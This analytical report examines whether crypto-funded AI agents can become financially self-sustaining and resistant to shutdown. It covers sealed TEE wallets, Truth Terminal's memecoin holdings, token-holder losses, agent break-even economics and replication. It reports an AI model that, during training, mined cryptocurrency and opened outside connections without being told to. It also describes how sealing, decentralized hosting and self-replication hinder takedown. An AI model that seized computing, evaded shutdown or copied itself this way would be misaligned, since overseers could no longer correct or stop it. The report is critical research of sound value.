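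### Automation, autonomy and what sealing adds

Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among five common misconceptions about crypto and AI. They trace it to a confusion between intelligence autonomy, the sense common in AI research, and execution autonomy, which blockchain developers use to mean resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet adds neither kind of autonomy and only automates payments.

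Automation does not require a blockchain, since software can already make payments through conventional financial systems. x402 supports cards as well as stablecoins. Allen and colleagues accept that blockchains have one relevant advantage, in that they process an agent's payment the same way as a person's and make it hard to block. But a hosted wallet loses much of this advantage when the company screens payments first. In its launch post for Agentic Wallets, Coinbase promises to give agents "the Power of Autonomy", but the product automates transactions within limits that Coinbase enforces.

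Allen and colleagues conclude that a wallet alone does not free an agent from human control. This is right for nearly all the commercial products, but an agent with a sealed key and rented computing has more than a wallet. The survey's account of trusted computers helps explain what the key and computing add together. Trusted computers can offer confidentiality, which keeps data secret; integrity, which prevents tampering; and availability, which keeps a program running. A TEE can provide the first two, but it stops when someone unplugs the machine. A public blockchain provides integrity and availability, but anyone can read what it stores, so a smart contract cannot keep a private key secret.

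Decentralized computing networks can help keep an agent running. They let many owners rent out their machines for cryptocurrency, often without asking who the customer is. If one owner unplugs an agent, a copy could continue on another machine if it has access to the key and enough money to pay. Hu and Long add that Venice.ai sells access to language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can buy that access itself. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) call the result "agentic sovereignty", meaning that an agent keeps running and controls resources, and its infrastructure prevents people from overriding it.

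Sealing an agent does increase its execution autonomy. The operator of an ordinary server can read an agent's key, take its money, rewrite its program and switch it off, but the operator of a sealed agent can only switch it off. On a decentralized network, a regulator may have to find several operators to stop the agent. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, though they say researchers still need to establish which threats are realistic. The word "unstoppable" overstates the gain, because a sealed agent usually runs on one machine or a few, while thousands of computers store and run an immutable contract at once.

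### What a sealed agent still depends on

Outsiders trust a TEE's certificate because the chip's maker, such as Intel or NVIDIA, vouches for the chip. If the maker withdraws that support after discovering a flaw, services that check certificates may refuse to deal with the agent. A flaw may also expose the agent's wallet key. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these chips, often with physical access to the machine, which its operator also has. A government with time and expert help might therefore recover the key, but it could not count on doing so.

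The operator also supplies the electricity and the network connection. In Spore.fun's case, Phala, the company behind the experiment, provided the servers, so a court order to Phala could have affected every agent. But if a court has a sealed agent switched off and the key does not survive in a backup or on another machine, the agent can no longer spend its coins and the court cannot return them to anyone. That may be enough to prevent further harm, but it will not compensate a victim.

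Many agents get their language model from another company, which can refuse to serve them. The company may also be able to influence their payments, because the sealed program signs the payments that the model chooses. It could change the model's answers so that an agent stops trading or even sends its money to an address controlled by a court. An agent can avoid this risk by running a freely available model inside the TEE, but it then needs enough income to rent a graphics processor with the same protection.

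If the suppliers of an agent like this are companies with known addresses, a court can order each of them to stop serving it. The court can also question whoever deployed the agent about what the program does. Hu and Fangting argue that such an agent leaves no operator to subpoena, because responsibility is spread among model suppliers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside it. Their argument overstates the difficulty in these cases, but the court would still need another way to obtain the coins, because neither the suppliers nor the deployer can sign a payment.

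## How AI agents have attracted money, and who gained from it

Most of the money AI agents have attracted has come from gifts and memecoins, joke tokens that people trade for fun and profit. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X whose wallet passed $1 million at market prices in October 2024. But a person held the keys to that wallet, and its tokens were hard to sell. Most of the money people spent on such tokens went to other traders, and little went to the agents. In the largest study of the market, a few thousand wallets took most of the gains.

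### Truth Terminal and the bitcoin grant

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, made Truth Terminal by further training Llama 70B, a freely available language model, on his conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It began posting on X in June 2024. Its posts covered many subjects but kept returning to an invented religion based on an obscene internet image, according to the philosopher Lazar (2024) in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*.

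The program wrote the posts, but Ayrey chose which messages it would answer and filtered out racist material. He also picked among versions of its text, he told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, began chatting with the account that summer. Squiffs writes in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the bot asked him for $10,000 to $15,000 to improve its model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "a little bit of financial security". On 9 July 2024 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted.

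Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey and that both men played along with the story of an independent AI. This reading is more sensible because Ayrey could rewrite the program or shut it down at any time.

### A token that somebody else created

An unknown person created the token Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in October 2024 on Pump.fun, a website where anybody can issue one. Protos reports that Ayrey said neither he nor the bot, Truth Terminal, had made it. The viral version of the story, in which Truth Terminal used Andreessen's money to launch a cryptocurrency and made a fortune, gets the token's origin wrong. The mistake was easy to make because the bot had earlier pitched a token launch to Andreessen, and Lazar notes that Ayrey had hinted at something similar in August.

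The bot contributed to GOAT by publicizing it. Traders who had bought the token drew the bot into talking about it, and the bot eventually posted an endorsement. The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the promotion, which is consistent with the traders having coaxed the bot, but Ayrey still had a say in which replies went out. He complained at the time that all the text the bot generated had turned into token promotion, and said he would have to rethink how it handled messages from other users.

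One user asked the bot for a wallet address so that people could send it some GOAT. It replied with one, and soon had about 1.93 million tokens, roughly 0.2% of the supply. All the GOAT in existence had a market value of about $4,000 at launch and almost $900 million at its October peak. The wallet's value rose with it:

- On 15 October the GOAT in the wallet was worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), a report from a blockchain analytics company.
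- On 20 October the price reached $0.52, which took the holding just past $1 million.
- The price then plunged because somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. It recovered within days to a new high of $0.85, at which the holding was worth about $1.6 million.

Truth Terminal had not traded at all. Its wallet had received a gift, and the gift had gone up in price.

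Promoters of other tokens noticed and began sending theirs to the same address. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* (2024) compares the wallet to a billboard, since people who looked it up would see the name of every token in it. By late October it held more than 300 kinds, most of them worthless. One called SCOOP fell from over $7 million in the morning to $4.4 million later the same day. By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds with a total market value of $43 million, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). A single donated token called BORI made up more than half of that value.

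### Why market value is not spendable money

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. That price may come from a very small trade, so the market value can be far larger than the amount buyers are ready to pay.

Suppose strangers create a billion units of a token called PUFF and give 100 million of them to an agent. The only place to trade PUFF is a pool, a smart contract that holds 50 million PUFF and $500,000 in stablecoins and exchanges one for the other. The price is the ratio of the two amounts, which is one cent per PUFF. At that price, all the PUFF has a market value of $10 million, and the agent's share is worth $1 million on paper. But the agent can't sell its share for $1 million, because the pool holds only $500,000 in stablecoins.

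In many pools, leaving fees aside, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must be the same after each trade as before it. For PUFF, the product is 50 million times 500,000, or 25 trillion. If the agent sells all its tokens, the pool will have 150 million PUFF and must keep 25 trillion divided by 150 million, or $166,667. The agent gets the remaining $333,333, a third of the paper value. The sale also cuts the price of everybody else's PUFF by 89%. If another holder had sold 100 million tokens just before the agent did, the agent would have received only $66,667.

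The same rule lets a small purchase create a large paper gain. If a buyer puts $100,000 into the original pool, the price rises from 1 cent to 1.44 cents. That adds $4.4 million to PUFF's market value and $440,000 to the value of the agent's holding, although the agent hasn't received any money.

Truth Terminal's $43 million portfolio had this problem in an extreme form. Vasileva writes that selling the tokens quickly would essentially have killed the projects behind them. Andreessen's $50,000 in bitcoin, by contrast, was far too small for its sale to move the price of bitcoin. An agent that needs to pay for servers can sell a gift of that kind for nearly its full value.

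### Who held the keys

Truth Terminal could not sign transactions. Lazar notes that people who tried to trick the bot into sending them money were wasting their time, because it could act only through Ayrey. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reported that Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, offered on 23 October to set up a wallet for the bot itself.

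Ayrey confirmed that he managed the wallet, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He promised to move it to a trust or similar legal entity, and to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. He also personally held 1.25 million GOAT that others had given him, worth over $800,000 in late October. He had given some tokens to friends and AI researchers. He said he had made no trades since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair.

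In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallet and the project's intellectual property. According to *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025), a review had found him legally responsible for both. The tokens were a risk for him because a tax authority might have valued them at market prices and sent him a bill he could not pay by selling them. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to the project without such a bill.

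The wallet also made its first large sale that month. It held millions of Fartcoin, another memecoin, and selling them on the open market would have pushed the price down. Ayrey and the project's financial committee instead accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would disturb the market. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the deal closed on 21 January and that some of the proceeds went into more GOAT. The foundation could now hire staff, award grants and buy graphics processors.

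So attention to a chatbot did turn into money that could buy computing power, as the third and fourth premises of the argument about unregulated agents require. But people made each decision, and a regulator or court with a complaint about the wallet could have gone to Ayrey at first and to the foundation later. Ayrey described the foundation as a short-term arrangement and hoped that Truth Terminal would eventually become an autonomous entity.

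### From 1,900 projects to ten

Truth Terminal's success encouraged many imitators. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they fared. It studies "DeFi investment agents", projects that promise to use AI to invest in decentralized finance. Yu, Zhao and Sui started with over 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI and kept the 1,035 that were about investing. They then closely examined ten prominent ones, chosen to cover different strategies and sources of money.

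Few of the ten did what the word "agent" suggests. Only three traded with pooled money, while two put users' funds into lending and similar low-effort strategies, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Four had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not tell from the blockchain whether a program or a person had started any given trade. They also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals, two popular toolkits for building agents. Virtuals had launched more than 17,000 agents, but its team said few of them could carry out advanced trades by themselves.

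The tokens attached to these projects nevertheless reached high prices. The largest was ai16z, named in parody of Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, a16z. It began as a DAO with a trading agent called Eliza. In January 2025 its tokens had a total market value of $2.7 billion, but its treasury never held more than $23 million. Some of that was in ai16z tokens, so the treasury's value depended partly on excitement about ai16z.

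The gap was far wider at some smaller projects and narrower at others. Axelrod's token reached a market value of $22.7 million, about 10,000 times the $2,244 its treasury held at its peak. Yu and colleagues say that Vader AI's ratio also passed 10,000, but it is about 5,200 when calculated from their own figures. The tokens of the large DeFi services they use for comparison are worth less than the money deposited in those services.

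These ratios are so high because a buyer of an agent's token normally pays whoever is selling it. If Carla buys $1,000 of GOAT from Dev, Dev gets the $1,000, and the only effect on Truth Terminal's wallet is a slight rise in its paper value. An agent receives money directly only if people give it some, its project sells new tokens, or it earns a fee on trades. The billions of dollars in headlines about AI agents were mostly the market value of tokens that other people owned.

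### Gains and losses in 925,323 wallets

To find out who had made money, Yu and colleagues compared the results of the treasuries of eleven projects on the Solana blockchain with those of 925,323 token holders. The projects, which included Truth Terminal and ai16z, each had a known treasury address and a token with a trading history.

The study used the number of tokens each wallet held at the end of each day. It treated an increase as a purchase at that day's middle price and a decrease as a sale, and assumed that each wallet sold its oldest tokens first. Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2. It has made $100 on the first batch. If the price then falls to $0.50, the second batch has lost $250 on paper, so the wallet is down $150 in total.

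By this measure, the holders as a group were $2.4 billion ahead at the peak, although the paper elsewhere gives $3.85 billion. By the end of February 2026 they were $191.7 million behind. The tokens had fallen 93% on average from their highest prices, and every one had fallen at least 88%. SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency, lost 54% between its high and low points in the main study period. The eleven treasuries had a combined profit of $34.3 million.

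According to the body of the paper, the top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains. The abstract describes them only as the top 1% of wallets. These 2,590 wallets, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 overall, gained $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. The other 256,000 or so profitable wallets averaged about $1,600. Some 575,000 wallets, or 62%, lost money, and the rest came out exactly even.

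Results differed a great deal between projects. Four of them accounted for more than nine-tenths of the wallets:

| Project | Wallets | Wallets that lost money | Median result | Combined result for holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | 66.6% | –$3.93 | about –$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | 53.8% | –$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 65.8% | –$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
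| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 78.1% | –$29.69 | about –$166 million |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets and produced 86% of the net loss. Without it, the remaining 915,000 wallets would have been about $26 million behind, which is a small sum for a market that was once worth billions. The median results are also small. The typical holder of an agent token lost a few cents or a few dollars, while a minority lost a lot. (The abstract describes the median as negative for every project, but for two of them it was zero.)

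A treasury's profit or loss did not predict whether its token holders made money. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury made a profit while its holders lost heavily, and Truth Terminal's holders were in profit although its treasury was at a loss. Yu and colleagues conclude that token holders have no reliable way to benefit from a treasury's success. They note that the gains resemble those of a pyramid scheme, in which early participants profit from later ones. They do not accuse the projects of creating this pattern by design, because the projects did not necessarily promise fixed returns and many speculative markets produce the same pattern.

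### How far to trust the figures

The method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer. Someone who received free tokens when the price was high, and still holds them, is counted as having lost money without spending any. This probably explains why Truth Terminal's treasury appears to have made a loss. Its tokens were mostly donations, which the method records as purchases at October's prices. The method also understates the gains of insiders who got free tokens, because it counts them as having paid the market price.

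Exchanges may cause a larger error. When customers deposit tokens at an exchange while the price is high and withdraw them after it has fallen, the exchange's wallet seems to have bought high and sold low. One wallet in the GOAT data lost $96.8 million, and the worst losses for ai16z, Aiccelerate DAO and Zerebro were $75.5 million, $56.7 million and $43.9 million. Together these four wallets lost $273 million, more than the net loss of $191.7 million across all 925,323 wallets. Yu and colleagues don't identify the four wallets' owners. If they are exchanges or trading pools, the net figure could be far too high or far too low, because the same error can also produce false gains.

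The figure of 925,323 is the sum of the eleven projects' holders, not a count of separate people. A wallet with both GOAT and ai16z tokens counts twice, and one person can have many wallets. The finding that a small group took most of the gains is more reliable than the exact totals because it holds in each of the three largest projects. The top 1% of winners in each took between 78% and 84% of the profits.

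The treasuries' $34.3 million is a running total that includes profits from past sales, so it doesn't mean that the agents still have the money. Yu and colleagues put ai16z's funds at about $139,000 in November 2025, down from the peak of $23 million. They list only $17,485 for Truth Terminal, but that may leave out some of its wallets, since the project had moved tokens to a new address in January.

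The projects in the study may not be typical, because it covers a single boom and crash and only projects whose treasuries were public. It excludes agents built on Virtuals from the profit calculations because buyers there must first acquire the platform's own currency, which makes it hard to assign gains to a particular agent.

Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Yu is also at Stanford University. Zhao is at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain, and at IC3, an academic research group on cryptocurrencies. These ties do not seem to have biased the numbers, which reflect poorly on the industry and come from public records that others can check. But the ties may have influenced the interpretation. The paper attributes the losses to an "immature market structure" rather than treating them as evidence against the business model, and one boom and crash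 cannot show which explanation is right.

### Gifts that agents lost

Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, which protected its money from the bot's mistakes. The agent Lobstar Wilde had no such protection and sent its tokens to a stranger.

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave his AI agent a wallet with $50,000 of SOL and told it to turn the money into $1 million. He also told it to "make no mistakes", according to HODL FM (2026). Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, arranged for the agent's wallet to receive fees from it, and gave the agent about 5% of the supply, according to ForkLog (2026). The agent had thus attracted a six-figure sum on paper within days of starting.

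A user on X then asked it for 4 SOL, worth a few hundred dollars, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent all 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens. Pash explained afterwards that a crash had wiped the agent's working memory. When it rebuilt its records, it mistook a gift of tokens from their creators for tokens it had just bought, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. Nobody had hacked the agent, and the payment was so large because its records were wrong.

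Reports differ on how much the agent lost. Marino and Juels put the tokens' value at $450,000 and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000, while ForkLog and DEXTools put it at about $250,000. The price of a days-old memecoin can easily change that much within hours. The stranger got only about $40,000 by selling the tokens, for the same reason that the agent in the PUFF example could not collect its million. That amount is the best measure of what the agent could have raised by selling them itself.

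In March 2025, a thief stole about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, from AIXBT, an agent that posts market commentary on X. The thief got into the dashboard that AIXBT's developers used to supervise and control it, and queued instructions to send the ether away. The developers said that nobody had tricked the language model. Ether is easy to sell, so the thief, unlike the stranger who received the LOBSTAR tokens, could expect to get close to the full value. By November 2025 AIXBT's token had 421,080 holders, but Yu and colleagues found only $3,393 in the agent's own treasury.

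## Whether an AI agent can pay for its own survival and growth

A gift or a memecoin boom can give an agent money once, but servers and language models cost money every week. An agent without a sponsor therefore needs a regular income larger than its expenses. None of the main public tests up to late 2026 shows an agent covering all its costs from work or trading for long, although agents became much better at paid work that year.

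### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe the path to a self-sovereign agent as four levels:

- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** The agent can browse the web, write code and use other software, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can stop it by ending the program or withdrawing its passwords.
- **Level 2, self-funded.** The agent controls its own money, buys its own services and expects to earn at least as much as it spends. It still runs in one place, so its host can stop it.
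- **Level 3, replicating.** The agent can rent more servers and start copies of itself, so the loss of one copy doesn't end the operation.
- **Level 4, self-sovereign.** The agent also revises its methods and code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income dries up.

In the model, a developer sets the agent's overall goal, such as steady revenue or long-term survival, and the agent changes only its means of pursuing it. Most commercial agents are at level 1. Spore.fun's first agent came close to level 2, since it paid for computing with the proceeds of its joke token. But Qu and colleagues point out that most projects of this type have no other source of income, so a change in a platform's policy can ruin them.

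### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets this condition over a chosen period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference is the cost of running the language model, tools are other paid software, and cloud covers servers and storage. Failed attempts are the computing and other services the agent uses on work it has to repeat or abandon.

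Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops at $5 each. It attempts 60 a week, and clients accept and pay for 40. Each attempt costs $2 in inference.

| Weekly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from 40 accepted descriptions | $200 |
| Inference for those 40 | –$80 |
| Tools | –$20 |
| Cloud | –$30 |
| Transaction fees | –$10 |
| Inference for the 20 rejected descriptions | –$40 |
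| Surplus | $20 |

The agent breaks even if clients accept 36 descriptions a week, and loses $5 if they accept 35. A 20% rise in the price of inference would add $24 to its weekly costs and turn its $20 surplus into a $4 loss.

The cost of running an agent varies widely. Qu and colleagues note that OpenClaw, a popular agent program, can be very expensive to run, while the developer of the MiniMax M2.5 model reports operating costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. They also cite a LinkedIn user whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week, or about ten cents per post. Running nonstop that week at a dollar an hour would have cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. However, this is one person's account of a single week, and it doesn't give the agent's actual costs.

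### How a surplus grows and how one loss can end it

Suppose the agent that writes product descriptions can start a copy of itself for $200, with $20 for setup and $180 in reserve for the copy's first week of costs. The agent saves $20 a week, so it can afford a copy after ten weeks. If every copy earns and saves as much, the number of agents doubles every ten weeks, reaching 32 after 50 weeks and 1,024 after 100. By then they would need more than 61,000 orders a week at the original price, so growth would probably stop much earlier for lack of demand.

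A single loss can also shut an agent down. After nine weeks the original agent has $180 in savings as well as its $180 reserve. If a fault then makes it send the same request to a language model all night, at a cost of $300, it has $60 left. It can't pay the next week's costs in advance, so it shuts down. A company could borrow or ask its owners for more money, but an agent without a sponsor usually can't do either.

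The agent failed even though it earned more than it spent in every normal week. Replacing the $300 would have taken 15 weeks of surplus, so if such faults happened every 15 weeks on average, the agent's expected surplus would be zero. Any estimate of its costs must therefore include rare disasters as well as routine failures.

Running many copies of an agent reduces some of these dangers. If each of 32 copies has its own wallet, a fault in one leaves the other 31 running. But if inference becomes 20% more expensive, all 32 start losing money at once. A shared wallet would let the copies cover each other's losses, but a single thief could then take everything.

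### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether clients would pay for an agent's work. It presents a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test has 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours. The median price was $200 and the mean $632.60. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

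The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs has since listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. The best score has risen more than eightfold in about a year, but the best agent still fails on nearly four projects in five.

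The headline score leaves out what the agents cost to run. Qu and colleagues complain about this gap in benchmarks generally, because an agent can complete a task and still lose money on it. The limits on spending per project allow a rough estimate:

| Agent | Projects accepted | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
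| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The figures in the income column are the share of accepted projects multiplied by the mean price. This assumes that clients pay only for accepted work and that accepted projects are worth as much as the others. The second assumption is probably too generous, because the successes in the early results were mostly sound effects, logos, advertising images and short reports, which tend to be cheap. If the accepted projects were worth the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt. However, the agents finished many projects without reaching the limit, so their real costs were lower than those in the last column.

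An agent that took every job in mid-2026 would thus have roughly broken even at best. With its higher score, Opus 5.5 would earn $134 per attempt at the mean price, or $43 at the median. It could make a good profit if each attempt cost around $50 and its successes were not mostly small jobs.

An agent could also improve its results by taking only the jobs it does well. To do that, it must recognize good work, which current models do poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human decisions on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge would submit a lot of work that clients refuse to pay for.

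The test also removes much of what makes freelancing difficult. The agent gets a complete brief and doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price or deal with a client who changes their mind. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation of a profession.

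Better models may also lower the price of the work they can do. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose 90% in a year, but the average income per contract fell 13%. Clients who once paid for a translation or a poster can now ask a chatbot, so they have little reason to pay an agent much more than the cost of the model it uses.

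### Running a shop

A business's profit depends on many connected decisions, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model gave discounts too readily and sold some goods below cost. A later phase with newer models did better, but staff still handled the physical work.

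Researchers can repeat such a test many times in simulation. *KiranaBench* (2026) puts a language model in charge of a simulated neighbourhood shop in India for 30 days. The shop earned 103,434 rupees under a fixed set of sensible rules and lost 114,995 with no manager. Among the models, Qwen3.8 had the best average, a profit of 13,683 rupees. Gemma 4 had the best single run, earning 37,226 rupees, but lost 40,762 in another.

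Two models did worse than no manager. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost an average of 193,411 rupees and LFM2.5 lost 126,554, because they kept ordering goods the shop couldn't sell. The accounts include the cost of those goods, but an independent agent would also have to pay for its own inference out of the profit. These results matter for agents designed not to depend on an AI company, because anyone can download models such as Gemma and gpt-oss and run them on a rented machine. They are weaker evidence about the strongest commercial models.

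Newer tests are more realistic. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent a simulated year to run up to four online shops, finding suppliers, negotiating prices and handling returns, and judges it only on its final balance. In *Business Arena* (2026), the agent's shop competes with other sellers who change their own plans, and the simulation deducts financial costs throughout. *KiranaBench* cites earlier online-shop and supermarket simulations in which, as in its own tests, agents kept the business going but fell well short of a competent manager.

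### Trading against simply holding

Trading seems to suit an agent with a crypto wallet because it requires no clients and no identity. If the agent already has bitcoin, trading helps only if it earns more after fees than keeping the bitcoin would, or earns as much with less risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed public research up to 31 August 2026 for evidence of "sustainable net alpha". This means returns that, after all trading costs, exceed what an investor could expect for taking the same risk, and that last through different market conditions. They found progress in prediction and in reading financial text, but no general AI method shown to deliver such returns.

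Zhu and Cai give several reasons why good test results disappear in practice. A model tested on past prices may have been trained on text about those years, and so may reproduce the known outcome instead of predicting it. Researchers who try hundreds of strategies will find some that worked by luck. A profitable signal can also fade once other traders copy it. Few studies contain audited records of trading with real money, and the evidence on crypto is thinner than on shares. They don't rule out that private firms have profitable systems, which the firms would have good reason to keep secret.

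One of the more detailed records from live markets comes from Hygentra, a company that sells AI trading tools. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) followed four of its agents for six and a half months, during which the market fell by 29% and recovered. Of the 2,627 positions the agents opened and closed, only 18% involved real orders, and the rest were simulated at live prices.

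The average trade made 0.05% after a trading fee. The best agent averaged a gain of 0.84% per trade, while the busiest, which made 57% of all trades, averaged a loss of 0.04%. If every position had been worth $1,000, the four agents together would have gained about $1,300, or $47 a week. These figures deduct only trading fees, so the agents would still have had to pay for inference and servers. Larger positions would earn more at the same rate of return, but an agent would need the capital first, so trading suits one that has already had a windfall.

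These returns are per trade, so they don't show what an account would have earned or whether it would have beaten holding bitcoin. Naja and colleagues cite a 2025 study of share trading, StockBench, in which most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding over several months, though the models in that study are now old. People also set the Hygentra agents' strategies and risk limits. Between 13 and 25 August, a configuration setting switched off the software that automatically closed positions at a set loss or profit. An agent trading alone with its only savings might not survive such an error.

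### Mining cryptocurrency without instructions

An agent can also balance its accounts by using computing power it hasn't paid for. Alibaba researchers describe such a case in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on ROME, a language model they trained to work as an agent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

During training, an AI model diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations that help maintain a blockchain. Alibaba's cloud firewall had reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in the researchers'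 logs when the model was using tools and running code. In another instance, the model had opened a remote connection to an outside computer. It had not been told to do either of these things, and its tasks did not require them.

The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting the model use tools under reinforcement learning. They responded by adding examples of safe conduct to the model's training data. Their account is credible because it draws on two separate sets of records and reflects badly on their own system.

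It is weaker as evidence that the model's goal was to make money. The researchers don't report how much it mined or who controlled the wallet that would have received the coins, so the model may have gained nothing it could spend. They also don't explain why mining would have helped it score better. But the case shows that an agent can start a money-making activity at its host's expense without anyone suggesting it. If an agent uses stolen computing power, the largest costs in the break-even condition fall to almost nothing, so even a small income leaves a surplus. Such an agent would have to stay unnoticed, and at Alibaba an ordinary firewall exposed the mining.

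### Replication and unstoppable agents

At level 3, survival depends on new working copies starting faster than copies are lost, a condition Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

The condition describes averages, so a small group of copies can meet it and still die out. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.3 new ones a month and is shut down at a rate of 0.2 a month, with every event independent of the others. The expected number of copies grows by about 10% a month, but a population that starts with one copy still has a two in three chance (0.2 divided by 0.3) of eventually dying out. For a population that starts with ten, the chance is two-thirds to the tenth power, or less than 2%. Authorities therefore have a much better chance of eliminating the copies if they act while there are only a few.

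However, copies of one agent are unlikely to fail independently, because they run the same code and probably the same model. A trick or a block that works on one may work on all. Allen and colleagues observe that even different AI models tend to fail in similar ways. An agent could reduce this risk by varying its copies, but it would have to test and maintain several versions of itself.

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Allen and colleagues worry about recent models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and about agents built with good intentions that do damage because their training only roughly captured what their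 developers wanted.

The survey cites experiments in which models created a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Models also completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers, but not the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that replication onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". That looks too confident, because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had already reported in May that models could spread by breaking into other computers. The paper added that current systems may lack a lasting motive to do so.

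Software can replicate by breaking into computers or by renting them, and only renting requires an income. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents its own servers with bitcoin. A person starts the first server, and each copy inherits economic settings that control when the software expands. The researchers tested the working code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market, before any full launch with real money. The project suggests that buying servers automatically doesn't require much intelligence, but tests on replicas can't show whether real customers would pay or how real hosting companies would react.

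Researchers have demonstrated several of the abilities an AI agent would need to replicate, cover its own costs and survive attempts to remove it. They have mostly done so in test settings and for each ability separately, whereas such an agent would need all of them at once.

### Whether self-funding is too hard, or too rare to matter

Qu and colleagues accept that self-funding is too difficult for most agents today. But they argue that an agent needs only one narrow kind of work that pays, and can use its reserves when it isn't earning. As models improve and computing gets cheaper, more kinds of work will become profitable.

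The first part of the reply is sound, and the Remote Labor Index results support it. An agent that fails on 79% of projects could still support itself with income from the other 21% if it could identify them. Scores are also rising rapidly, so present losses may not continue.

The argument from falling costs is weaker, because costs fall for everyone. If an agent can write a product description for $1 instead of $3, so can thousands of other agents and the clients themselves, and the price will tend to fall too. Cheaper computing may then help an agent survive without giving it the surplus it needs to grow. An agent with an owner also has advantages, such as a bank account, a legal name and someone to cover an occasional loss. An independent agent's one advantage is that no owner takes its profits, so it can work for little more than its costs.

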